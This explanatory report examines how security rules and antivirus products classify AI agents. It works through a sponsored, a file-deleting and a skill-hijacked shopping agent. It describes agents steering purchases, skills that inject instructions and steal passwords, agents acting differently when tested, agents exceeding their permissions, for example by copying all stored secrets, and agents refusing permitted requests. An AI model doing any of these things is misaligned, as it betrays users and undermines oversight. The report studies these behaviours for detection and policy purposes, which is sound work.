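The sponsored version is unwanted software under Microsoft's rules, because its maker gives no prominent notice of its "purpose and intent". It doesn't fit any of Microsoft's malware types. It also breaks AppEsteem's rule ACR-006, which is enough to put it on the Deceptor list.

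The FTC's unfairness test also counts against the sponsored version. Suppose it steers a user to a $48 kettle when an equally good one costs $40. The $8 loss is small, but the FTC can treat small losses to many people as substantial, and a million such purchases would cost users $8 million. Users could not reasonably avoid the loss because they could not see the bias. The maker might argue that commission pays for a free agent, but the honest version offers the same benefit without the loss. How the FTC would apply the test is still a prediction. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that its cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about an "AI lawyer", and that it is unclear how the agency will treat agents that favour their makers.

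Neither Microsoft's nor AppEsteem's rules directly cover an agent that deletes personal files. Microsoft's rules forbid removing software without permission but do not mention documents or photographs. AppEsteem's ACR-125 forbids affecting unrelated files, but only while an app is uninstalling. The best fit is ACR-015, "Keep your promises", which the maker would have violated if it had advertised the agent as safe to use around personal files.

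Losing the only copy of important files could count as a substantial injury under the FTC's test. The maker would point to backups, a restricted mode and the agent's benefits to everyone else. The FTC's case would be stronger if the maker had known about the fault and could have fixed it cheaply.

In the hijacked version, the skill and the agent should be classified separately. The skill is malware. It is a trojan because it looks harmless, and a password stealer because it collects passwords. The agent is at most vulnerable software in Microsoft's scheme. Under ACR-015, AppEsteem would examine whether the agent's maker had added controls against a takeover. The FTC would have a simple case against the skill's author, if it could find them, and a much less certain one against the agent's maker.

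| Version | Microsoft's categories | AppEsteem's rules | FTC's unfairness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Clean, perhaps after an "unknown" warning | Passes, unless it takes other people's commission | Passes |
| Sponsored | Unwanted software | Deceptor-level violation (ACR-006) | Probably unfair |
| Deleting | No clear category | Possible violation of ACR-015 | Depends on what the maker knew and could prevent |
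| Hijacked | Skill is malware; agent may be vulnerable software | Skill is malicious; agent may violate ACR-015 | Skill's author acted unfairly; maker's liability uncertain |

### Does a label need intent?

When an agent harms people, its maker will often be able to say truthfully that nobody meant it to. This is a reasonable objection to calling the agent "malicious", since Microsoft's general description of malware and the Ninth Circuit's 2023 definition both refer to intent.

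Blaming an AI tool for an app's behavior is a poor objection to calling the app "unwanted". AppEsteem's *Compliance Guardrails* (2026) describes a customer who blamed an AI coding tool for a deceptive app. AppEsteem had threatened to list the app unless the customer stopped distributing it immediately, and it based that demand on what the app did.

AppEsteem then tried such tools and found that they would readily build a deceptive app when told to maximise revenue and limit detection by antivirus software. The maker of a shopping agent could similarly produce a deceptive agent by training its model to maximise commission, without ever asking it to mislead anyone. A rule that required proof of intent would not cover that agent.

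Security products can also block an action without determining its cause. CrowdStrike advertises protection against malicious actions by OpenClaw, whether they result from prompt injection or the model's own errors. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a similar approach to liability. According to Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, they describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and would judge them by objective standards instead of by state of mind.

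The cause still matters for predicting what an agent will do next, but it can be difficult to establish. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, points out that people weigh price against quality, status and ethics, and that an agent may have to guess how a user weighs them. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) warns that a genuine mistake may be hard to distinguish from favouritism. The agent that chose the $48 kettle, for example, might have inferred that its user cared about quality. Over many purchases, however, genuine mistakes should not keep favouring the shops that pay.

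### Defective, vulnerable or unwanted?

The maker of the deleting version could argue that its agent is a faulty product, and that security companies do not label every faulty product as unwanted software. For example, a word processor that crashes and loses a document is not spyware. On this view, customers should complain, ask for refunds or sue, and antivirus software should not flag the agent.

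The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the legal duty of care as an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and the duty of loyalty as an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own. The sponsored version is disloyal, while the deleting version is at worst careless. The rules on unwanted software were written mainly to deal with disloyalty.

A maker can break Microsoft's disclosure rules even when the harm began as a careless mistake. Suppose the maker learns that its agent sometimes deletes personal files because of a defect, but keeps distributing it and calling it safe. The maker is then failing to tell users about something important that the software does, which is one of Microsoft's grounds for calling software unwanted.

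The label "vulnerable software" covers flaws that an attacker could exploit, so it fits an agent open to prompt injection but not one that deletes files unprompted. Every agent that reads web pages or email is open to prompt injection to some degree, and a label that fits them all would not help anyone choose between them. The label would be more informative if analysts kept it for a specific weakness that the maker knows about and has not fixed.

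The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* takes a harder line on companies that say their models are too complex to control. It argues that if a model is too opaque for a company to ensure that its agent acts in good faith, that is a reason not to release the agent. This is persuasive for an agent with free access to someone's bank account. But applying it to every agent that might make a mistake would keep many useful products off the market, including agents that do act in good faith.

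### One act, a rate or a pattern?

One violation can be enough to get ordinary software flagged. AppEsteem (2017) announced that it would call out apps that failed any of its Deceptor requirements, and Microsoft classifies software as unwanted if it does not "fully demonstrate" the behaviours that keep users in control. These strict thresholds are workable because an installer that hides a component from one tester usually hides it from everyone.

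Single acts are a less reliable basis for classifying an agent. Suppose the deleting version destroys a personal file once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs 100 tasks has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a million people each give the agent one task a day, it will destroy about 100 files a day.

A rule that classified an agent as unwanted or malicious for any unauthorised act would also apply to a great many products. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite a report by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive real people. These were tests rather than ordinary consumer use, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often consumer products do this. But it suggests that an analyst who looked hard enough could find a violation by almost any capable agent.

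The threshold for calling an agent harmful depends on whether the harm is deliberate or accidental. One act is enough if someone built the software to do it, as with the skill that steals passwords, because every copy will try the same thing. For accidental damage, the threshold depends on how often it happens, how bad it is, and what the maker told users about it. An agent that deletes photographs should be classified as harmful at a much lower error rate than one that saves receipts in the wrong folder.

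A pattern is the only useful evidence of steering. A single recommendation of a sponsored kettle proves nothing, since that kettle may be the best one. A consistent preference for worse or more expensive products from paying shops is much harder to explain innocently. The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a US Senate bill on consumer agents, similarly counts a "pattern or practice of violations" by an agent against the company that provides it. However, if a pattern is required, some users will lose money before it becomes visible.

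### Program, version, skill or configuration?

Labeling the whole program would be wrong when a malicious skill has hijacked it, because the same program is harmless on computers without that skill. Security companies have begun to treat skills separately. Antiy CERT, for example, reports that its antivirus engine detects and removes individual malicious skill files.

A skill can be malicious even if it contains almost no code. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, examined a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that none of them had flagged. The harmful part was a set-up instruction for users to download and run a program from elsewhere, which other skills from the same publisher also included.

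Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a skill that turned an honest agent into something like the sponsored version. The skill, "Money-radar", was presented as an adviser on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Whenever a user invoked it, its instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products with affiliate links and to always use those links. The publisher could change the list, and therefore the advice, at any time without changing the skill's files. OpenClaw deleted the skill after Unit 42 reported it.

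Removing a skill does not always undo what it did. Unit 42 describes earlier skills that set up a scheduled task on the computer that kept the attacker's connection open after the skill was removed. A label on a skill therefore needs to cover whatever the skill installed and, in a case like money-radar, the server that supplies its instructions.

If the fault is in a remote model, the program's version number may be of little use, and the label would have to identify the model and the dates when it behaved badly. Sometimes the problem is a configuration. If the deleting version destroys personal files only when the user has given it full disk access, a warning about that setting is accurate, and a warning about the restricted mode is a false positive. However, a maker that turns full access on by default is responsible for the result.

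Labelling everything a company makes as unwanted or malicious would go too far. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) reports that some antivirus companies defend a disputed detection by pointing to unrelated software that the same maker released years ago. AV-Comparatives, which tests antivirus products, rejects such arguments because companies that applied them consistently would eventually flag almost every clean program.

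A sensible rule is to label the smallest part that accounts for the harm and that the user can remove or turn off. That part is the skill in the hijacked version and the whole agent in the sponsored version, where the bias is built into a ranking that users can neither see nor change. The rule also helps assign responsibility correctly. *AI Agents are not ready* observes that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an agent does.

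### What would a duty of loyalty add?

Suppose the sponsored version's maker adds a clear notice: "Shops pay us to rank them higher." The agent would then meet the main disclosure rules, and a charge of deception would probably fail, but the agent would still steer people to worse deals. Several authors have proposed duties that would apply to it despite the notice.

Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes three possible roles for a company that provides an agent. The company could act as a fiduciary, who must put a client's interests first, as a lawyer must. It could supply only a tool and leave all the risk with the user, as some companies' current terms do. Or it could be a contractor whose duties depend on a specific agreement.

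Genasci Smith and colleagues favour the fiduciary model. They argue that disclosure works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. An agent's user may never see the options it rejected. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label made little difference, which supports the doubt about disclosure.

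They propose four obligations for developers and for the companies that offer agents to users:

- Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions.
- Do not let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- Use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
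- Get the user's affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The sponsored version would still violate the second obligation after its maker added the notice. However, Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with regulated fields such as health care and finance, so the maker of an agent that buys kettles might not owe these duties for some time. They place the duties on companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages.

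Senator Warner's bill, introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, covers shopping directly. It was pending before a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine analyzed it that month. Under the June draft, an agent must not manage a user's purchases in a way that benefits the agent at the user's expense, causes reasonably foreseeable harm, or conflicts with the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users could not waive these duties by any form of consent, so the sponsored version's new notice would not release its maker from them.

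That ban on waivers is the most debatable part. The Anti-Spyware Coalition's approach assumed that people could knowingly accept unwelcome behaviour in exchange for a free program. Some people might accept a slightly worse kettle to get a free AI agent. The case for overriding their choice is stronger when the agent buys without showing the alternatives, because they cannot tell how much they are giving up.

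The bill also leaves out much of what a local agent does. It concerns agents that act for users on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser and acts as the user, which is how the shopping agent works. The firm adds that the bill does not allocate losses when an agent misunderstands an instruction or follows an injected one.

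*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) treats an agent like a contractor and tests whether it keeps to an explicit agreement with its user. Across 47 scenarios, models sometimes unexpectedly refused requests that the agreement allowed, citing doubts about their authority. A shopping agent that refuses to buy anything would not meet most of the criteria for unwanted software, but it would not be loyal to its user. The scenarios are too few to show how common such refusals are.

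| Proposal | Test it would add | What it would change for the shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Does the agent steer users to partners against their interests? | Disclosure would no longer excuse the sponsored version |
| Office of Senator Mark Warner | Did the agent profit at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm or defy reasonable expectations? | Could cover careless purchases as well as steering, but perhaps not agents that use the user's own browser |
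| Greenwood | Did the agent do what its agreement with the user required, and stay within it? | The result would depend on how the agreement describes ranking and file access |
| Ayres and Balkin | Did the agent's conduct meet an objective standard? | The deleting version's maker could not rely on a lack of intent |

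## Can security products detect an agent that works against its user?

Security products can often detect an agent that reads saved passwords or sets a program to run at startup. They are much worse at telling whether the user wanted these actions, and they have almost no way to detect that an agent recommended a more expensive kettle because a shop had paid the agent's maker.

### How a product reaches a verdict

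If someone downloads the free shopping agent onto a Windows laptop, Defender can examine it with more than a dozen engines, according to Microsoft. Some run on the laptop and others on Microsoft's servers.

The oldest method compares a file with signatures, which are patterns or fingerprints that analysts take from known malware. A match is strong evidence, but a malware author can often avoid one by altering the file slightly. Defender therefore also uses heuristic rules, which check for characteristics similar to those of known malware, and small machine-learning models that classify a file within milliseconds. If an author has packed a program to hide its contents, an emulator unpacks it.

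Defender also checks the reputation of the file and of the web address it came from. A new shopping agent has little reputation, so it could trigger the warning for unknown software. Microsoft advises developers to build trust by publishing through its store or by adding a digital signature. Unlike a file signature, a digital signature identifies the publisher and shows that nobody has tampered with the file.

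If the checks on the laptop are inconclusive, Defender sends Microsoft a description of the file or the file itself. It can block a suspicious file for a few seconds while larger models examine its contents. Microsoft can also run the file in a sandbox and classify what it does there.

Behavioural detection starts once the agent is running. Defender compares sequences of actions with rules written by Microsoft's experts, inspects network activity, checks which program started which, and scans commands before they run. Behavioural detection has become more important because many attackers no longer use malware. The Hacker News cites a CrowdStrike report in which 82% of detections in 2025 involved no malware, because the attackers used valid passwords and trusted tools.

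Users and developers can submit a program to Microsoft, which analyses it and creates a detection for every Defender user if the program meets Microsoft's criteria. A developer who thinks a verdict is wrong can ask the security company to review it.

Independent testers also dispute verdicts. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists excuses that antivirus companies give for flagging harmless files, such as that a program is too new, that no customer has complained, or that its licence doesn't disclose what data it transmits. AV-Comparatives rejects most of these excuses as grounds for calling a file malware. But undisclosed data collection is a good reason to call a program unwanted, and AV-Comparatives suggests that companies explain such detections instead of giving them all the same label.

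File checks are particularly weak against AI agents because they examine the program on the laptop, not the model on a remote server. If the maker ranks products on its own server, the honest and sponsored versions of the shopping agent can have the same installer and valid digital signature.

### How often antivirus products disagree

Antivirus products now classify common malware very similarly. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) ran 10,000 recent malware samples against 20 consumer products in March 2026, and every product stopped at least 99% of them. The products differed far more on harmless files. On the same set of clean files, Kaspersky raised 2 false alarms and Panda raised 54.

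A product's record can also change quickly. AV-Comparatives counted 3 false alarms for Microsoft Defender in March 2026, down from 27 six months earlier. The clean files may have differed between the tests, so the drop does not prove that Defender improved that much.

Most of the direct evidence about unwanted programs is old. *The Company You Keep* (2013) compared two lists of mobile malware on the same population of phones. One list marked 154 devices as infected and the other marked 144, but both lists marked only 13 of the same devices. The researchers thought one reason was that some companies treated potentially unwanted programs and intrusive advertising as malware, while others did not.

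Researchers who wanted to separate potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) from malware had to set their own boundary. *Catching Worms, Trojan Horses and PUPs* (2016) counted a file as harmful if at least 30% of antivirus products flagged it. It classed a harmful file as a PUP if more than 10% of the products' labels also contained words such as "adware" or "toolbar". This gave 15,350 PUPs and 1,228 pieces of malware, but a different threshold would have moved some files from one group to the other. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) still described the boundary as blurry and different from one security company to the next.

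Agreement can be misleading too, because antivirus companies do not always reach their verdicts independently. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes an earlier study that scanned 14,000 malware samples every day for more than a year. The study found five groups of products whose verdicts tended to change together, and concluded that companies widely copied each other's labels. Some companies also license the same technology. In the March 2026 test, eight of the 20 products used an engine from Avast, Avira or Bitdefender under a different product name. If Avast, AVG and Norton all flag an agent, their verdicts may therefore reflect a single judgment.

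Security companies also disagree about websites. *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (2024) checked about 1.07 million web domains with VirusTotal. The security companies behind its results disagreed about 94,521 domains and unanimously flagged only 141. In most of the disputed cases, a few companies saw a threat but the large majority did not.

AppEsteem's shared list of Deceptors has probably made verdicts on unwanted software more consistent. *Announcing the first set of Certified Deceptor Fighters* (Batchelder and Jia, 2019) lists the first seven products to pass AppEsteem's test. But nobody has published a comparable test of how these products classify AI agents.

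### Harmless agents that look like attackers

*When AI agents look like attackers*, published by the security company Sophos, examined which behavioural rules AI coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor set off on Sophos customers' Windows computers over seven days in June 2026. Among the rules that block an action, those on credential access made up 56.2% of the total and those on execution, meaning suspicious ways of running code, made up 28.8%. Sophos counted affected machines, so an agent that repeated the same action on one computer did not inflate the figures.

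The most common credential rule blocks programs that decrypt the passwords and other login data stored in a browser. One popular add-on for coding agents did this to operate a browser for its user. Sophos considered the activity almost certainly benign, but thought it was right to block it because a password thief would do the same.

Other cases were harder to judge. Claude Code closed a user's browser and ran a script that read the browser's stored login data. It also listed the credentials saved in Windows, on a computer where someone had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts. Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not establish what the script was for.

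Codex was trying to download the Python programming language from its official website. Sophos blocked the download because Codex had used a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. Codex tried several variations, then switched to another tool, which Sophos also blocked. Security analysts used to treat this kind of persistence as a sign that a human attacker was at the keyboard.

Sophos plans to adjust some rules and keep others. It had already relaxed a rule, more than five years old, against a way of formatting commands that attackers use to disguise them and agents also use. It thinks rules against risky acts, such as decrypting browser passwords, should stay in force whoever is responsible. The distinction is sensible because the formatting itself is harmless, but decrypting a password exposes it whatever the agent's purpose.

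The percentages cover only the rules that agents triggered on the computers of one company's customers. They do not show what share of agents triggered a rule, so they cannot be used to calculate a false positive rate.

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* examined 86 investigations from July 2025 to June 2026 that Sophos staff had tagged for AI activity. Only 34 involved genuine attacks, while 25 involved harmless developer tools that had set off behavioural rules and 27 merely contained an AI-related keyword. Nearly all of the genuine attacks infected people through fake versions of AI products rather than the real ones.

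The security company Intezer found an even lower share of attacks. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports that Intezer reviewed about 16.9 million security alerts from businesses, of which about 73,000 involved AI tools. Intezer classified 94.1% of those 73,000 as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. None of the attacks was a compromise caused by a company's own agent. Even the genuine installer for Claude Desktop had triggered ransomware warnings.

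Alerts of this kind grew by 685% between February and June 2026, according to Fishbein. Intezer's system closed 81.7% of them automatically and passed only 5.4% to a human analyst. Intezer has a commercial interest in showing that businesses need help sorting alerts, but its results are consistent with Sophos's. The 5.8% was not trivial. Most of those alerts concerned agents running with permission prompts switched off. In one case, an agent that needed a single access token copied every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file.

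Sometimes even a careful investigation cannot establish whether an agent was acting for its user or for an intruder. In July 2026, Elastic, another security company, investigated a Mac on which Claude Code had made a local program reachable from the internet. The agent logged in to the program through a temporary web address, retrieved figures on advertising spending and set up background tasks to keep the connection open. The requests could have come from someone managing their own advertising dashboard remotely or from an intruder. Elastic recommended that analysts reconstruct the whole session instead of judging each event separately, and record both explanations if the evidence supports both.

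All three companies mainly studied business computers, and many of the agents belonged to developers. A home user's agent may run fewer commands and cause fewer alarms. But home users have no security team to call when warnings appear, and may learn to dismiss them.

### If one agent in a hundred is harmful

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when harmful agents are rare. Suppose a security company tests 10,000 agents, of which 100 are harmful. If its test catches 95% of the harmful agents and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it will flag 95 harmful agents and 495 harmless ones.

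| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful agents | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless agents | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All agents | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are correct. If the company removed every flagged agent automatically, it would remove about five harmless agents for each harmful one. If only one agent in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

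These rates are illustrative, and good file scanners make far fewer mistakes. Emsisoft, an antivirus company, reports that its product raised no false alarms on 100,000 legitimate files in a March 2026 test. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the company in the example would flag only about 10 harmless agents, and 90% of its alarms would be correct. But judging an agent's conduct is harder than recognising a malicious file, because the same conduct may harm one user and help another. The Sophos and Intezer findings suggest that behavioural rules are still far from a false positive rate of 0.1%.

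A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the company put its 590 flagged agents through such a check with the same error rates, about 90 harmful and 25 harmless agents would be flagged again, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Human review can serve as the second check. Asking another antivirus company that licenses the same engine would add little.

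### Why commercial steering leaves no trace

Endpoint rules detect technical events, such as a program reading a password store, changing a security setting or contacting a suspicious address. The sponsored shopping agent does none of these things when it ranks a $48 kettle above an equally good one for $40. It opens the same pages as the honest version, fills in the same form and pays with the same card. The only difference on the laptop is the kettle in the basket, and no rule can identify it as the wrong one without information about what the user wanted and what else was on sale.

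Excessive data collection can be almost as hard to detect. An agent whose model runs remotely sends information to its maker all day, usually over an encrypted connection. If the maker starts keeping shopping histories for marketing, the traffic may still go to the same address. Fishbein describes the flow of company data to outside AI services as nearly invisible to endpoint tools.

The four versions of the shopping agent would therefore give a security product very different amounts to work with.

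| Version | What happens on the laptop | Likely response from a security product |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Opens shop pages and uses a saved card | Usually none, but perhaps a false alarm if it reads stored login data |
| Sponsored | The same as the honest version | None |
| Deleting | Erases files in folders that the user has opened to it | Perhaps a warning if many files disappear at once |
| Hijacked | Collects saved passwords and sends them to a stranger | A good chance of a block, by a rule that also stops some harmless agents |

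The tiny share of real attacks that Intezer found among the alerts it examined is weak evidence that agents serve their users well, because an agent that steers purchases towards its maker's partners would not have caused an alert.

### How many purchases would a tester need?

Researchers have exposed steering by giving models the same kind of choice many times. A security company could test a finished agent the same way, but it would need a lot of testing to establish a small bias.

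Suppose an honest agent picks a worse sponsored product 5% of the time, simply by mistake, and a biased agent does so 8% of the time. After 100 purchases each, a tester would expect about 5 bad choices from one and 8 from the other, a gap that could easily be chance. The usual standards are 5% significance and 80% power. The tester then has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two agents that are really the same, and an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. The number of runs needed for each agent is approximately:

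n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,060

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the power. If each agent made 1,060 purchases, the tester would expect about 85 bad choices from the biased agent and 53 from the honest one.

The number of test runs needed depends heavily on the size of the bias. If the biased agent made a bad choice 6.5% of the time, the tester would need about 3,780 runs of each agent. At 40%, roughly 20 would be enough. Repeated testing is a practical way to catch an agent that blatantly favours sponsors, but a maker could keep the bias too small for most testers to have the resources to detect. Even three extra bad purchases in every hundred, at $8 each, would cost users $240,000 over a million purchases.

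The tester also needs a baseline for comparison, and the maker is unlikely to supply a copy of the agent that doesn't favor paying sellers. The tester can instead build an imitation shop and swap the sellers' names between products. If the agent still prefers the paying seller when that seller's name is on a worse product, quality cannot explain its choice. The tester should also vary the products, since 1,060 attempts to buy one kettle are weak evidence of how the agent chooses a hotel. If the maker replaces the remote model during the test, the results will mix two different agents.

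The 5% significance level means that about 5% of honest agents would fail the test by chance, so a company that tested 10,000 agents this way would wrongly accuse hundreds of honest ones. It should retest any agent that fails, using new products, before it publishes a label. Even then, the test could show that the agent favors certain sellers, but not why. To call the agent sponsored, the company would also need evidence that those sellers paid.

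### What logs could add

A log of an agent's actions could supply much of the information that endpoint rules lack. For a purchase, a useful log would record the user's request, the products the agent examined, the price and seller of each, the product it chose, and any commission its maker received. An analyst could then check whether the agent had seen the $40 kettle and passed over it. With permission from enough users, the analyst could also study thousands of real purchases without having to stage test purchases.

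Logs would help separate the agent's acts from the user's. Security software normally attributes whatever an agent does to the person whose account it uses. Sophos investigated two cases in which a malicious software package had run on a customer's computer, but could not determine whether a person or an agent had installed the package.

Reviewing logs can also uncover serious events too rare for testing to catch. According to Sophos, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model crossed from the test into real systems. That is about one run in 47,000, so a tester who carried out 1,060 runs would almost certainly have seen none.

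Anthropic was reviewing its own runs, an advantage that outsiders lack. A security company would depend on what the maker chose to record, and a maker that hides its commissions is unlikely to log them. The agent's own explanations would not be an adequate substitute. A separate program that recorded each page and payment would be more trustworthy, though it would still miss any ranking done on the maker's server. It would also hold an intimate record of the user's life, so it would need the same limits on access and sharing that apply to any other monitoring tool under the criteria for unwanted software.

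### An agent that behaves better when tested

Repeated testing works only if an agent treats a tester as it treats everyone else. Microsoft's types of potentially unwanted application (PUA) already include "evasion software", which tries to escape detection by security products, including by behaving differently when they are present.

The description clearly fits a shopping agent programmed to rank products honestly whenever it detects Defender. It should also fit an agent whose maker recognises testers' accounts on its server and turns off sponsored ranking for them, even though the security company is then observing from outside, without a product on the computer. Critics allege that Honey treated auditors in much the same way.

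A model might also learn during training, without anyone intending it, to behave more carefully when a task looks like a test. Microsoft's description covers this if an analyst emphasises "behaves differently", but may not if they emphasise "actively tries to evade", which suggests a purpose. The first reading suits agents better, because users lose the same protection whether or not the difference is deliberate.

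Read too literally, though, the description would cover many harmless agents. When Sophos blocked a download by Codex, Codex tried another tool, so it did behave differently in the presence of a security product. But it was still trying to fetch a legitimate program, and it hid nothing. An agent may also take fewer risks on a test computer because the computer contains no personal files. A fair rule would apply only if the agent treated users worse when it had no sign that anyone was checking.

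A tester could look for such a difference by giving the same agent the same tasks in an obvious test and in a setting as close as possible to ordinary use. If the agent picked the worse sponsored product 5% of the time in the test and 8% of the time in the ordinary setting, the tester would again need about 1,060 runs in each to detect the difference. The ordinary setting is harder to arrange, because a new account that buys a thousand products in a week from a security company's network does not look like a customer's. The tester would probably have to recruit volunteers and run the agent on their computers, through their accounts.

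## Who should decide when the companies that classify software also sell agents?

Microsoft writes criteria for unwanted software, enforces them through Defender and sells AI agents under the Copilot name. Google has its own policy on unwanted software and makes Antigravity, the agent that erased a developer's drive. Each company may therefore have to decide whether a competitor's agent, or its own, is unwanted software.

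A company that both classifies software and sells agents might be too harsh on a rival's agent or too lenient with its own. US courts give rivals some protection, because a security company that blocks a competitor for anticompetitive reasons can lose its legal immunity. This doesn't help users when a company fails to flag its own product. Microsoft changed Recall after outside researchers criticised it, and users could not have counted on Microsoft's Defender to flag it.

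Microsoft also uses safety as a selling point. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Tweaks Windows to Slow Google Chrome Downloads* describes a banner that promotes the Edge browser's safety features to people about to download Chrome. Mozilla's *Over the Edge 2.0* (2026), an update of an earlier study of Microsoft's design tactics, warns that seemingly minor design changes can have large effects on what people do, though Mozilla has its own interest because it makes a competing browser. The banner is an advertisement, not a malware verdict, but the two are hard to tell apart when the same company issues both.

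Security companies that sell no agent have a different reason to hesitate before blocking one. Customers who like the agent may blame the security product.

### Microsoft and Claria

In late 2004 Microsoft bought an anti-spyware product from Giant Software, and early the next year it released a test version as Windows AntiSpyware. The tool recommended an action for each suspicious program it found. For programs from Claria, the maker of Gator, it recommended "Quarantine" until 31 March 2005, when Microsoft changed the recommendation to "Ignore". The tool still notified users about the programs and let them choose removal from a menu.

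The change attracted little attention until the press reported that Microsoft was in talks to buy Claria. Less than a week later, Eric Howes, a consultant to another anti-spyware company, Sunbelt Software, tested four Claria programs and found the new recommendation on all of them (Naraine, 2005, *Microsoft Downgrades Claria Adware Detections*). At the time, Claria's adware was on more than 2% of consumer computers, according to the security company Webroot.

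Microsoft replied that Claria had asked for a review in January and that "absolutely no exceptions" had been made for it. Mike Nash, who ran Microsoft's security business, denied any connection with a purchase. InternetNews' *Microsoft Shifting Adware Approach?* reported that Microsoft had also lowered its warnings for programs from WhenU, 180solutions and other adware companies. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats, said the changes appeared "above board".

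The similar treatment of Claria's competitors is good evidence against a special favour, but it doesn't show that the new ratings were right. In *Microsoft Irks Watchdogs with Claria Downgrade Explanation* (Naraine, 2005), Howes praised Microsoft's published criteria but criticised how it applied them. For example, Microsoft's tool recommended ignoring eZula's adware but still recommended removing a harmless free program that eZula used as bait. Microsoft never bought Claria, and the date of the change does little to settle whether Claria got a favour, since companies can negotiate for months before newspapers find out.

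The technology writer Ed Bott objected most to the secrecy. In *Dear Microsoft*, Bott (2005) argued that Microsoft had decided to rate prominent adware makers "Ignore" if they met a minimum standard of disclosure. He wanted Microsoft to publish Claria's request and its own reply, make its detection database searchable, and give control of it to a neutral third party. The first two proposals would be easy to adopt for agents. If the maker of a shopping agent persuaded Microsoft to withdraw a warning, users could then see whether the agent itself had changed or Microsoft had only changed its label.

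### Sony BMG's hidden software

Later in 2005, security companies had to decide what to do about copy-protection software from Sony BMG, a large and respected record company. The software, called XCP, was on 52 albums, and Sony BMG sold more than 2.1 million of the CDs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Antipiracy Software Opens Door to Electronic Intruders*. Playing one on a Windows computer could install a rootkit, software that hides files and programs from the computer's owner. The rootkit could also hide other people's malware. XCP sent information to Sony, and trying to remove it damaged Windows.

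The researcher Mark Russinovich exposed Sony's rootkit on 31 October 2005. In *Real Story of the Rogue Rootkit*, Schneier (2005) describes how security companies responded. F-Secure was the first and loudest critic. McAfee added detection on 9 November, and Symantec released a removal tool on 11 November, the day Sony suspended production of the discs. Microsoft waited until 13 November to announce that it would act. McAfee, Symantec and Microsoft dealt only with the part that hid the software and left the copy protection in place.

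Bruce Schneier, a security expert, accused the security industry of colluding with media companies. He thought Symantec called the hidden software, a rootkit, "legitimate" only because a multinational corporation had installed it. He inferred the collusion from the companies' slow response and gave no evidence of an agreement. In *Tough Decisions*, Seltzer (2005) only partly agreed with his criticism that the industry should have found the rootkit earlier, and thought the case raised difficult questions.

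The security researcher Dan Kaminsky told MIT Technology Review that antivirus companies feared breaking the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts tools for getting around copy protection. That fear would explain why they removed the rootkit and left the rest of XCP in place, but not why Symantec at first did not consider XCP malware at all. Three months later, in *Learning from Sony*, Kaminsky (2006) complained that the industry had still not addressed Schneier's concerns.

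Symantec's Vincent Weafer defended the company's position by distinguishing malicious code from technology that others can use maliciously. The maker of an agent could make the same distinction after a prompt injection, often with good reason. But it was a weak defence of XCP, which hid from the computer's owner whether or not an attacker exploited it.

### Edge, Chrome and the rule on consent

Popularity can also change the written rules. AppEsteem's ACR-042 requires an app to get the user's permission before it installs unrelated components or contacts other companies. On 13 August 2026, AppEsteem still told makers that this meant "more than opt-out". But the installers for Edge and Chrome had stopped asking users to accept the licence and privacy policy, and the download page instead stated that anyone who downloaded the browser agreed to them.

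Under its existing policy, AppEsteem would have put both Edge and Chrome on its Deceptor list. It didn't, because it expected that no antivirus company would enforce the listing. Customers would assume that their antivirus product had made a mistake, and would disable or uninstall the product. AppEsteem also thought it unfair to hold smaller companies to a standard that Google and Microsoft refused to follow, so it relaxed the rule for everyone. AppEsteem wrote that the makers of widely wanted programs in effect decide what counts as unwanted behaviour, "whether or not that decision seems irresponsible to the rest of us".

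The new rule has limits:

| A notice on the download page is enough for | A notice on the download page is not enough for |
|---|---|
| Accepting the licence and privacy policy | Lowering the computer's security |
| Collecting data on how people use the app | Changing defaults or settings in other apps |
| Interrupting the installation with offers | Accepting an offer to install other software |
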